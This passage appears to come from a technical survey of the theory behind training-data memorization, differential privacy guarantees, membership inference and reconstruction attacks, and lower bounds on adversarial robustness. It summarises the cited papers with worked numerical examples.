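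In one task, each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. A cluster fixes the values at a small set of positions, and all other positions are random. Suppose d is 10,000, a cluster fixes 300 positions, and the learner has one example from it. The learner cannot tell which 300 positions are fixed, but it can count how many positions in a new string match the example. A new string from the cluster matches at about 5,150 positions and an unrelated string at about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50 in both cases. If the learner assigns a string to the cluster when it matches at more than 5,075 positions, it is wrong about 7% of the time.

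This method stores all 10,000 bits of the example, of which 9,700 are irrelevant. Storing fewer bits makes it less accurate. If it stores only 1,000 bits, the average numbers of matches are 515 and 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the error rate rises to about 32%.

Brown and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must retain at least a fixed fraction of the n × d bits in a dataset of n examples, each d bits long. In another task, which imitates predicting the next symbol in a text, a near-optimal learner must retain almost all the information in a large subset of its examples. This storage is necessary because data is scarce. For some of these tasks, a learner with enough examples to identify the relevant positions could produce an equally accurate model that is exponentially smaller.

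The proofs assume that clusters are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot separate the two.

### From a test point to the stored data

Brown and colleagues' result covers specific tasks with binary data and counts only clusters with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) develops a method that applies to other kinds of data and to larger clusters.

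The ordinary data-processing inequality only rules out a gain in information. A strong data-processing inequality applies when a step is so noisy that at most a fraction ρ of the information can survive it. Suppose B is a copy of a random bit string A in which each bit has a 45% chance of being wrong. The correlation between corresponding bits is 0.1, and ρ is its square, 0.01. Any summary of B that contains one bit of information about A must therefore contain at least 100 bits about B.

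Feldman and colleagues apply this to a classifier that decides whether a new point belongs to a cluster. In their main example, each point is a list of d numbers. The numbers in an unrelated point are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A point from the cluster is a common centre multiplied by a small factor λ, plus random noise. The learner knows the general setup but not the centre.

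1. The model can contain information about a new test point from the cluster only through the training examples. The chain runs from test point to dataset to model.
2. If the model's error rate is at most α, it contains at least (1 − 2α) × log2((1 − α)/α) bits about such a test point. With less, it could not distinguish the point from an unrelated one that often. For an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 2.5 bits.
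3. The test point and the dataset are only weakly correlated, so at most a fraction ρ of the model's information about the dataset is also information about the test point. The model must therefore contain at least 2.5/ρ bits about the dataset.
4. Some of those bits describe the cluster's centre, which the model has to learn anyway. A second strong inequality, for the chain from centre to dataset to model, limits them to a fraction τ of the total.
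5. Subtracting them leaves at least (1 − τ) × 2.5/ρ bits. This is the excess memorization, and it is the same quantity that Brown and colleagues measure.

For normal distributions, the average of the n training examples contains all the dataset's information about the centre, which makes ρ and τ easy to calculate. The lower bound is (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n) times the minimum from step 2. Feldman and colleagues set λ to a constant divided by the fourth root of d, which makes the cluster just distinct enough to learn from one example. The bound is then proportional to d/n.

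### What more examples save

With d = 10,000 and constants left out, d/n gives 10,000 bits for one example, 1,000 for ten and 100 for a hundred. To include the constants, take λ = 0.16, at which a learner with one example can reach an error rate of 10%. The formulas then give these minimum amounts for any learner with an error rate of 10% or less:

| Training examples | Fraction ρ | Total bits about the dataset | Fraction τ | Excess bits |
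|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 3,870 | 3% | 3,770 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 476 | 21% | 377 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 137 | 72% | 38 |

More examples raise ρ, because the noise partly cancels out in the average, so the model needs less information about the dataset to recognise a test point. They also raise τ, so more of the information the model stores can be about the cluster instead of individual examples.

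A simple method nearly matches the lower bound. It averages the examples, keeps roughly the first d/n coordinates of the average, and checks how well a new point aligns with them. At λ = 0.16, a 10% error rate requires about 10,000 coordinates with one example, 1,200 with ten, and 350 with a hundred. Each coordinate takes a few bits to store.

The third number is well above d/n because a hundred examples are at the edge of the range in which the two bounds match. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bounds match, up to a logarithmic factor, only when n is at most a small constant times √d, which is 100 here. The lower bound holds for every n, but they know of no method that matches it for larger datasets.

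How quickly extra examples reduce memorization depends on the problem. For a binary version of the cluster task, the bound is again about d/n at first, but the necessary memorization falls to almost zero once n exceeds roughly √d × log d, because a majority vote at each position then recovers the centre. In the task with fixed positions, the bound falls much faster, by a factor of four with each additional example, because an irrelevant position soon takes different values in different examples and the learner can discard it.

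When a dataset contains many clusters, their contributions add up. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common clusters and 7,000 examples, so a typical cluster has about seven. Few clusters have only one example, so a bound that counts only those is very weak. Under the newer bound, an accurate model must still retain about d/7 bits for a typical cluster, up to constants, or around 1,400 bits if d is 10,000.

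### How far the bounds reach

None of these theorems shows that anyone can read the stored information. For example, the average of ten examples contains hundreds of bits about them without reproducing any. Brown and colleagues point out that their bounds do not settle whether an attacker with limited computing power could recover the data.

The theorems also concern particular learning problems, and nobody has proved that language models face the same ones. Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face similar problems. A model represents similar contexts by nearby points, so rare topics form small clusters, and predicting text about a rare topic requires recognising its cluster from a few examples. This argument makes the bounds a plausible explanation for why language models retain training data, but it doesn't give a minimum number of bits that a real model must retain.

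Attias and colleagues studied a problem in which the model is a vector of length at most 1, and learning means finding the direction in which the data points lean. They measured memorization by the success of membership inference, and proved that for every accurate learner, there is some data distribution for which an attacker recognises a large share of the training examples and almost never mistakes a fresh example for one of them. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) responded with a counterexample in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) refer to it in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, and warn that the necessity of memorization "should not be interpreted too broadly".

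Sefidgaran and colleagues start with any trained model for this problem and compress it.

1. They project the model's vector onto a small number of random directions. With 10,000 training examples, about 4,600 directions are enough, although the original vector has on the order of 10^16 coordinates or more.
2. They add noise to the resulting numbers, which removes fine detail.
3. They map the numbers back to a vector of the original size.

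On average, the new model has nearly the same generalization error (the gap between its loss on new data and on the training data). But no attacker can reliably recognise its training examples, whatever the data distribution. An attacker who recognises a fixed share of them with some probability must wrongly flag fresh examples with at least that probability. Liu and colleagues strengthen this guarantee. For large datasets, an attacker who flags 60% of the training examples in half of all attempts must also flag, for example, more than 59% of the fresh ones in almost half of all attempts.

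The two theorems are compatible because the earlier one assumes that the model's vector has length at most 1, while the compressed model's vector can be longer. The counterexample shows that a seemingly technical restriction on the model's form can determine whether memorization is necessary.

It does not refute the bounds for clusters, which place no such restriction on the model. A compressed classifier is still computed from the data, so if it is accurate, the d/n bound applies to it too. The measures also differ. Whether an example was in the training data is one bit, so an attacker can learn at most n bits about membership in total, whereas the retention Brown and colleagues measure can reach n × d bits.

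### Text recovered from production models

Extraction experiments measure how much training text people can get a model to reproduce. They can prove that a model has retained a text, but the model may also retain text that they fail to extract. Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that at least 0.852% of the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT in 2023, was extractable.

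In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched a book almost word for word. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run on each model recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may be due more to its safeguards than to how much of the book it had memorized. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results.

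The experiments covered eleven books still under copyright, most of them chosen because an open model had memorized them well. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, so the highest figures are not typical. All four models are now outdated, and the figures do not show how much text their successors would reproduce.

These results are also weak evidence for the theorems. Passages from a famous novel probably appear many times in the training data, so repetition can explain why a model retains them. The lower bounds concern examples from small subgroups, which Brown and colleagues consider the most likely to be sensitive. Their own experiments come closer to testing whether models retain such examples. They trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial clusters. An attacker who could only query the finished models was very successful at reconstructing a training example when it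 was the only one from its cluster.

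## What privacy guarantees promise and what they cost

An accurate model may have to retain details of individual training examples, and attackers may be able to extract some of them. Developers can limit this by adding random noise to what the model learns from each record. Differential privacy is the standard measure of how much protection the noise gives, and it covers every possible attack on the output. The noise also makes models and statistics less accurate, and for several tasks researchers have proved how much accuracy must be lost.

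### Epsilon and delta

Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as one patient's file. A randomised algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[output on D is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output on D′ is in E] + δ.

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any result. This limit is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. Researchers call the guarantee pure if δ is zero and approximate otherwise.

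The allowance δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Suppose a program publishes each record in full with probability 0.001 and does nothing else. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but in a database of a million people it exposes about a thousand people's records.

A privacy guarantee reduces the accuracy of a single statistic only slightly. One patient changes the number of diabetics in a hospital database by at most one, so random noise with a typical size of 1/ε hides the change. Training a neural network requires more noise because it uses each record many times. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes how each record would change the model's parameters, shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, and adds normally distributed noise to every update.

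Later processing of a private output preserves the guarantee, provided it does not use the data again (*Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'*, 2024). But the guarantee weakens for people who contribute several records. According to a rule in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015), if ε is 1 for one record, it is 5 for a group of five, and δ is 86 times as large.

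### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference:

1. Let E be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "member".
2. The true positive rate is the probability of E when the training data include the record. The false positive rate is the probability of E when they do not.
3. By the definition, the true positive rate is at most e^ε × (false positive rate) + δ.

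With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker finds at most 2.7% of members. If there are 1,000 members among 100,000 candidates, the attacker on average flags at most 27 members along with 990 other people. This is an information limit, so it holds even for an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows every other record.

Applying the same argument to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit. Together, the two limits cap the attacker's accuracy at 73% for ε = 1 if both answers are equally likely beforehand. For ε = 10, the cap is above 99.99%, so this bound guarantees almost no protection. Yet Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) report in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that an ε below 10 is a common rule of thumb in deep learning.

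### Guarantees in total variation distance

Developers can instead limit the total variation distance between the models trained with and without a record. If the distance is at most 0.10, an attacker's true positive rate exceeds their false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points, and their accuracy is at most 55%. This limit is the same as differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.10.

In *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) derive a formula for the noise this requires. They study training that makes E passes through the data. Each pass has M steps and assigns each record to one of them at random. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the maximum length of a record's contribution.

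1. In the worst case, a record shifts the update at its step by 1/σ standard deviations. They measure this change by the chi-square divergence, the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1, which is e^(1/σ²) − 1.
2. The attacker does not know which step contained the record. Averaging over the M possible steps divides the divergence by M.
3. The passes are independent, so one plus the divergence multiplies from pass to pass. The total is c = (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1.
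4. The total variation distance is at most √c/2.

With 100 steps, 10 passes and σ = 1.737, c is 0.04 and the distance is at most 0.10.

A guarantee of this kind says little about attackers who rarely make false accusations. At a false positive rate of 0.001, a distance of 0.10 still allows a true positive rate of 0.101. Ertan and van Dijk show that the divergence gives a stricter limit, because the gap between the two rates is at most √(c × FPR × (1 − FPR)), where FPR is the false positive rate. This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which also gave the limit on safety gates. In their training runs it allows a true positive rate of at most 0.0092. For the same runs they report an ε of at most 1.022 at δ = 10^-5, which is stricter still at low false positive rates:

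| False positive rate | Limit from total variation | Limit from chi-square | Limit from ε and δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.92% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 11% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 28% |

All three limits hold at once, so the smallest in each row applies. The difference matters because an attacker who makes a few confident accusations can do more harm than one who is right slightly more often than chance. In an extreme case, a program that publishes a random tenth of its records has a total variation distance of only 0.10, but it exposes the people in those records with no false positives.

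### From parameters to concrete risks

Whether a person's record is in a dataset is often less sensitive than what the record contains. Kulynych and colleagues convert privacy parameters into limits on three attacks other than inferring membership: singling out a person, inferring an attribute such as a diagnosis, and reconstructing a whole record. They assume an attacker who knows everything except the target record and has a baseline chance of guessing correctly without seeing the output.

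The argument treats the attack as a membership test that returns a positive result when the guess is correct. If the output did not depend on the target's record, the guess would be correct with at most the baseline probability, which acts as the test's false positive rate. The attack's probability of success is therefore at most the highest true positive rate that the privacy guarantee allows at that false positive rate.

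For ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker has at most a 0.027% chance of inferring a random four-digit code, compared with 0.01% for guessing. For a yes/no secret with even odds, the limit is 82%. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that stricter limits are possible for yes/no secrets.

A single pair of ε and δ can greatly overstate the risk, because a mechanism satisfies many such pairs at once. The US Census Bureau's state-level data from 2020 have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^-10. Under a standard conversion of these two numbers, an attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing. Kulynych and colleagues use the full curve of achievable error rates and find that it could gain at most 52.

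They also report that an attacker who wants to infer a disease affecting one person in 10,000 gains less than 0.001 points. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they measure the gain against the best blind guess, and always guessing "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time. Even an attacker who learned everyone's diagnosis with certainty would gain only 0.01 points.

### What an auditor needs

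A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on leakage, but the limit may be higher than the actual leakage, or the software may contain a bug. Auditors therefore attack trained models and use the success rate of an attack to calculate a lower limit. If an auditor correctly identifies 10% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of other examples, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3. A failed attack doesn't prove that leakage is low, because a better attack might succeed.

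Attacks can be less accurate than a privacy guarantee allows. Ertan and van Dijk trained 150 pairs of image classifiers whose training data differed only in one mislabelled photo of a cat. Their attack identified the models trained with the photo with 51.3% accuracy, although the proved limit was 55%. The attacker sees only one model, and the score used in the attack varied 62 times as much between training runs as it changed, on average, when they added the photo. For a simple linear model, they could calculate the best possible attack, which was 53.3% accurate. The limit was again 55%, so in some training problems it is not far from what an attacker can achieve.

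Auditors also need to know what ordinary data look like to tell whether a model's behaviour on a record is unusual. They usually learn this from reference samples, fresh records from the same population. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) ask how many such samples an attack requires. They study an algorithm that averages n normally distributed records, each a long list of numbers, and publishes the result with added noise of relative size ρ.

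If the attacker does not know the data's variances and correlations, a successful attack can require on the order of n + n²ρ² reference samples, where n is the number of records the algorithm used. Ignoring constants, this is about a million samples for n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, or 100 times the number of records. An attacker who knows the variances and correlations may need only about 1/ρ² = 100 samples.

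The reason is that some combinations of the numbers may vary so much that they hide the trace of an individual record. An informed attacker gives these combinations less weight, but an attacker with too few reference samples cannot find them all.

This lower bound applies even to attacks that barely beat guessing, with a true positive rate of 51% and a false positive rate of 49%. It holds when each record contains at least on the order of n + n²ρ² numbers and the attack must work for every normal distribution. Haghifam and colleagues point out that practical attacks use at most a small multiple of n samples, mainly to set a threshold, and could not benefit from more. Audits based on these attacks may therefore underestimate the risk when an attacker has a lot of public data about the population.

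### Reconstruction from accurate answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim gave the first proof that protecting privacy limits accuracy, showing in 2003 that too many accurate answers about a database reveal its contents. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the argument for a database in which each person has one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows everything else about these people and asks how many members of various groups have a secret bit equal to 1.

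Suppose there are 100 people, the attacker asks about every possible group, and each answer is within 5 of the truth. The attacker then picks any list of secret bits that fits all the answers to within 5. This list is wrong about at most 20 people:

1. If it were wrong about more than 20, it would be wrong in the same direction about more than 10. Say it gives all of them a 0 when their true bit is 1.
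2. One of the questions was about exactly this group. The true count for it is more than 10 higher than the count in the attacker's list.
3. But the published answer is within 5 of both counts, so they differ by at most 10. This is a contradiction.

If every answer about n people is within αn of the truth, the attacker recovers all but 4αn of their secret bits. The proof holds however the bits are distributed, but it assumes that the attacker can tell the people apart by their other data. The attacker must also ask 2^n questions, which is about 10^30 for 100 people.

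Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and a standard optimisation method finds the answer quickly, but it works only if the errors are well below √n. For 10,000 people, that means well below 100, or 1% of the database. Cohen and colleagues report successful attacks on Diffix, a commercial system that was supposed to prevent reconstruction with less noise. They also describe a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018, which motivated the Bureau to adopt differential privacy.

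*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that the theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. This is correct, since the theorems allow some errors and require many suitable questions. A differentially private system can answer simpler questions, such as how many people are below each age, with errors far below √n.

Larger errors do not guarantee privacy either. Suppose a database answers every question from the same random half of its records and scales up the result. The errors are then typically around √n or somewhat larger, and no attacker can reliably recover the secrets of the people left out, but the answers may still expose everyone in the chosen half.

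### Fingerprinting and the number of records

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, prove that differential privacy can increase the number of records an algorithm needs. Suppose each record has d yes/no attributes, and an algorithm must estimate the share of "yes" for each attribute to within 1/3. Without privacy, the algorithm can estimate the shares in the population from a number of records proportional to log d. With approximate differential privacy, every algorithm needs about √d records, up to logarithmic factors.

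The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace illegal copies of films or software. A publisher hides a different string of bits in each customer's copy. Several customers may combine their copies to disguise where a pirated version came from, but wherever all their strings have the same bit, the pirated version has it too. A good code still lets the publisher identify at least one of them.

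1. Build a database in which each person's record is one of these strings.
2. Where everyone has the same bit, the true average is 0 or 1. An estimate within 1/3 of it rounds to the correct bit.
3. The rounded estimates therefore act like a pirated copy, and the tracing procedure names someone in the database. At least one of the n people must be named with a probability of roughly 1/n or more.
4. If that person's record is replaced, the estimates no longer depend on their string, so the procedure almost never names them. One record has changed a probability from about 1/n to almost zero, which differential privacy forbids when δ is much smaller than 1/n.

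The best codes for n people have about n² bits, so the argument applies whenever n is below roughly √d. Private algorithms that need about √d records exist, so the bound is nearly tight. Ignoring constants, the estimates for a million attributes need tens of records without privacy, about a thousand with approximate differential privacy, and about a million with pure differential privacy.

The accuracy requirement is very weak, because an error of 1/3 allows a share of 50% to be reported as 20%. The bound does not depend on unusual data either, since Bun and colleagues prove it for independent random records with independent attributes, as long as the algorithm does not know the shares in advance. The tracing procedure is a membership inference attack, and Haghifam and colleagues note that later researchers used such attacks to prove limits for many other estimation and learning tasks.

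### Rules that no private algorithm can learn

For some tasks, no amount of data is enough to learn with differential privacy. Suppose a researcher wants to learn the blood pressure above which a device sounds an alarm, using readings labelled "alarm" or "no alarm". Without a privacy requirement, she can use the lowest reading labelled "alarm" as the threshold. With 43 random readings, there is at least a 15/16 chance that this threshold has an error rate of at most 1/16, no matter how finely the device measures. But that threshold is one patient's exact reading, so publishing it violates differential privacy.

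*Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves that the number of readings any private method needs for the same accuracy, with ε = 0.1 and a sufficiently small δ, grows with the number N of possible thresholds. If there are infinitely many thresholds, no private algorithm can learn the rule. The theorem assumes correct labels but requires the algorithm to work for every distribution of readings, so a private method may still succeed on a particular distribution.

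The lower bound grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log* N, the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm of N before the result falls below two. For the 2^64 values of a 64-bit number, log* N is only 4. The impossibility therefore depends on infinite precision and is no obstacle for a single threshold on a real computer.

Later work showed that a class of rules can be learned under approximate differential privacy if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when the learner predicts labels one at a time and sees the right answer after each. For thresholds over infinitely many values, the adversary can keep choosing a reading in the middle of the remaining range, so the number of mistakes has no limit.

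The exact number of examples that private learning needs remains unknown for most classes. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) shows that when a rule contains several independent problems, the numbers of examples they require add up. One such rule accepts a record if each of d measurements lies within its own range. Earlier results gave a minimum proportional to d + log* N, and the new minimum is proportional to d × log* N. For 1,000 measurements stored as 64-bit numbers, this raises the minimum from 1,004 to 4,000, leaving out constants. A known algorithm matches the new bound up to logarithmic factors.

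Dharangutte and Sanyal also construct pairs of classes that have the same Littlestone dimension and the same VC dimension, which determines how many examples learning requires without privacy. Private learning can still require very different numbers of examples for the two classes in a pair, so no formula based on these two dimensions alone can give that number accurately.

### Federated learning

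In federated learning, many devices or institutions train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. A phone, for instance, computes an update from the messages stored on it and uploads only the update, which the server combines with updates from other phones. This does not guarantee privacy, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

If people do not trust the server, each phone can add noise to its data before sending it, so that each report is differentially private on its own. This is called local differential privacy, and it needs many more users to reach the same accuracy as when a trusted server adds the noise. Suppose the server wants to know whether 50% or 51% of users have some property, and each phone sends one report with parameter ε and δ = 0.

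1. Any report is at most e^ε times as likely from a user with the property as from one without it, and vice versa. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore at most t times their sum, where t = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).
2. Moving from 50% to 51% of users changes the probability of each report by at most a share of 2t × 0.01. The KL divergence between the two situations is then at most 4t² × 0.01² nats per report.
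3. Divergence adds up over reports. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance stays below 1/2 until the server has 1/(8t² × 0.01²) reports.
4. Up to that point, the server's average error rate is at least 25%.

For ε = 1, t is 0.46 and the limit is about 5,850 reports. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 500,000. Without privacy, t is 1 and the formula gives 1,250. In a simple method that comes within a factor of four of the limit, each phone reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise reports the opposite. For ε = 1, that probability is 73%, and the server needs about 21,300 reports for an average error rate of 25%. Bun and colleagues credit John Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright with the first bounds of this type, from 2013.

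Most of this loss of accuracy comes from not trusting the server. If 10,000 phones randomise their reports at ε = 1, the estimated share of users with the property has a typical error of about one percentage point. If a trusted server instead collects the true answers and adds noise only to the total, the typical error is about 0.014 points. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum of the updates can provide much of this gain in accuracy without requiring people to trust the server with individual updates.

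### The accuracy of private language models

Private training also makes it harder to learn from the rare examples discussed in the previous section. If a model that has never seen a photo labels it correctly 10% of the time, training on that photo with ε = 1 and a negligible δ can raise this to at most 27%. Training on other photos of the same kind can help, but a model that depends on single examples learns much less from them.

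For language models, much of the measured loss of accuracy depends on which training data the guarantee covers. Ertan and van Dijk privately fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, with ε close to 1. It reached 87.5% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, compared with about 95% usually reached by ordinary fine-tuning, and about 90% at sorting news articles into four topics. An image classifier that they trained from scratch under the same guarantee averaged only 40.8% on a ten-class test on which ordinary training typically exceeds 90%.

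RoBERTa could rely on its pretraining, which was not private. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. To avoid this, its developers trained a one-billion-parameter language model privately from the start, using the same mix of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. They acknowledge that the model is still less useful than models trained without privacy.

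A better analysis can recover some accuracy without weakening the protection. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same film reviews and required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 percentage points over guessing. When they used an earlier method to calculate the necessary noise, the model reached 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. With their own method, they found that about 20% less noise was enough, and accuracy rose to 70%.

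The guarantee may also cover less than people expect. It usually protects a single record, which for text from the internet is often one document. A person's phone number may appear in several documents, and each additional copy weakens the protection.

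## Adversarial inputs and corrupted training data

Some attackers try to extract information from a model, and others try to make it give wrong answers by altering its inputs or tampering with its training data. For example, an attacker can change a photo's pixels too slightly for people to notice, yet an image classifier may give a different answer. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still gets right when an attacker chooses the worst change up to a fixed size.

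### When permitted changes overlap

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs by a single number. One cat has the value 0.40, one dog has 0.55, and an attacker may change any value by up to 0.10. The attacker can raise the cat's value to 0.47 or lower the dog's to the same number. Whichever label the classifier gives to 0.47, it will be wrong for one of the two animals. The same problem arises whenever two examples of different classes are at most twice the attacker's limit apart.

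Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn these conflicts into a formula for the least possible error. If there are equally many cats and dogs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Pair up cats and dogs that conflict, using each animal at most once. Under attack, every classifier gets at least one member of each pair wrong.
2. Choose the pairing with the most pairs. If a share m of the cats have a partner, every classifier errs on at least a share m/2 of all animals.
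3. Some classifier has exactly this error. For a finite set of examples, this follows from a classical theorem about matchings.

If we add a second cat at 0.42 and a second dog at 0.90, both cats conflict with the dog at 0.55. That dog can have only one partner, so m is 1/2 and the least possible error is 25%. A classifier that answers "cat" below 0.6 achieves this, because it gets only the dog at 0.55 wrong.

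For general distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving a cat onto a dog costs 0 if they conflict and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest possible average cost, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2. Without an attacker, only identical examples conflict, so C is the total variation distance and the formula becomes the first section's bound for two similar situations.

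### Bounds for image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated this minimum for pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos), using 2,000 training images per class. When they limited how much the attacker could change any pixel, the minimum error was almost always zero. It became positive only at a limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough for the attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey.

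They also limited the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The minimum error rate then rose with the size of the changes, but classifiers trained to resist attacks had error rates above this minimum. The gap was especially large on CIFAR-10, where training stopped converging at a limit of 1.5.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more than two classes, where counting pairs is no longer enough. With three equally common examples from three classes, a classifier gets at most a third right if the attacker can move all three to the same input. If the attacker can make any two of them coincide, but not all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two candidates gets half right.

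For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they found a minimum error of zero at Euclidean limits of 1 and 2. The best provably robust models at the time had error rates of 60% and 80% at these limits. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, derived similar minimums for cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimise during training.

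A minimum of zero shows that some classifier handles those particular training images, perhaps by storing them all, but it gives little information about new images. Suppose two classes had exactly the same distribution, with each image made of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. No classifier could beat guessing on new images. But with 2,000 samples from each class, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 73 standard deviations apart, so the calculated minimum would be zero for all changes up to 36 standard deviations.

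### The law of robustness

A model may need many parameters to store its training examples smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant. They prove that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples of d numbers each with a training error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. A training error that low means the model has matched some of the random errors in the labels.

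The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property that high-dimensional normal distributions have, for example. If inputs of length about 1 satisfy it, any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all of them. For labels chosen at random from 1 and −1, the proof is a counting argument:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it cannot equal 1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. One of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
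2. About half of the n examples require that rare value. Leaving out constants, the chance that the function fits them all is at most e^(−nd/L²).
3. If the model can represent N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N × e^(−nd/L²).
4. With p parameters of 32 bits each, N is at most 2^(32p), so ln N is at most about 22p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless L² is at least on the order of nd/p.

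CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 numbers each. Ignoring constant factors, a model with p = n = 50,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √3,072, or about 55. Its output can then rise from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.04. With p = nd, or about 154 million parameters, the minimum Lipschitz constant is 1, and a function with that constant needs a distance of 2 for the same rise. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as the roughly n needed just to fit them.

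A matching construction places a smooth bump at each training example, whose height equals the example's label. Storing the examples and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. For smaller models, Bubeck and Sellke first project the inputs to p/n dimensions, which gives a Lipschitz constant on the order of √(nd/p).

The bound is much weaker in absolute terms. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with explicit constants. For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size with purely random labels and p = n, it gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of 0.055 at best. Any function that equals 1 at one point of length 1 and −1 at another already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the two points are at most 2 apart.

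The law also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound for any bounded inputs, but it grows only like n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. With 50,000 examples, this factor is 2.1 in 15 dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with an earlier experiment on MNIST's 60,000 digits, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters. They guess that the digits effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, which puts nd, the number of examples times the dimension, between 1 and 10 million. The jump came at fewer parameters than that, but they consider the classical rule of one parameter per example further off. They describe the comparison as highly speculative.

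A developer can avoid the law by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. Distilling a large model into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small model's parameter count determines the limit, up to a logarithmic factor.

### The law for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. Most classifiers compute a score for each class or, with two classes, a single score whose sign determines the answer. Multiplying all scores by 0.01 makes the Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller without changing any answer.

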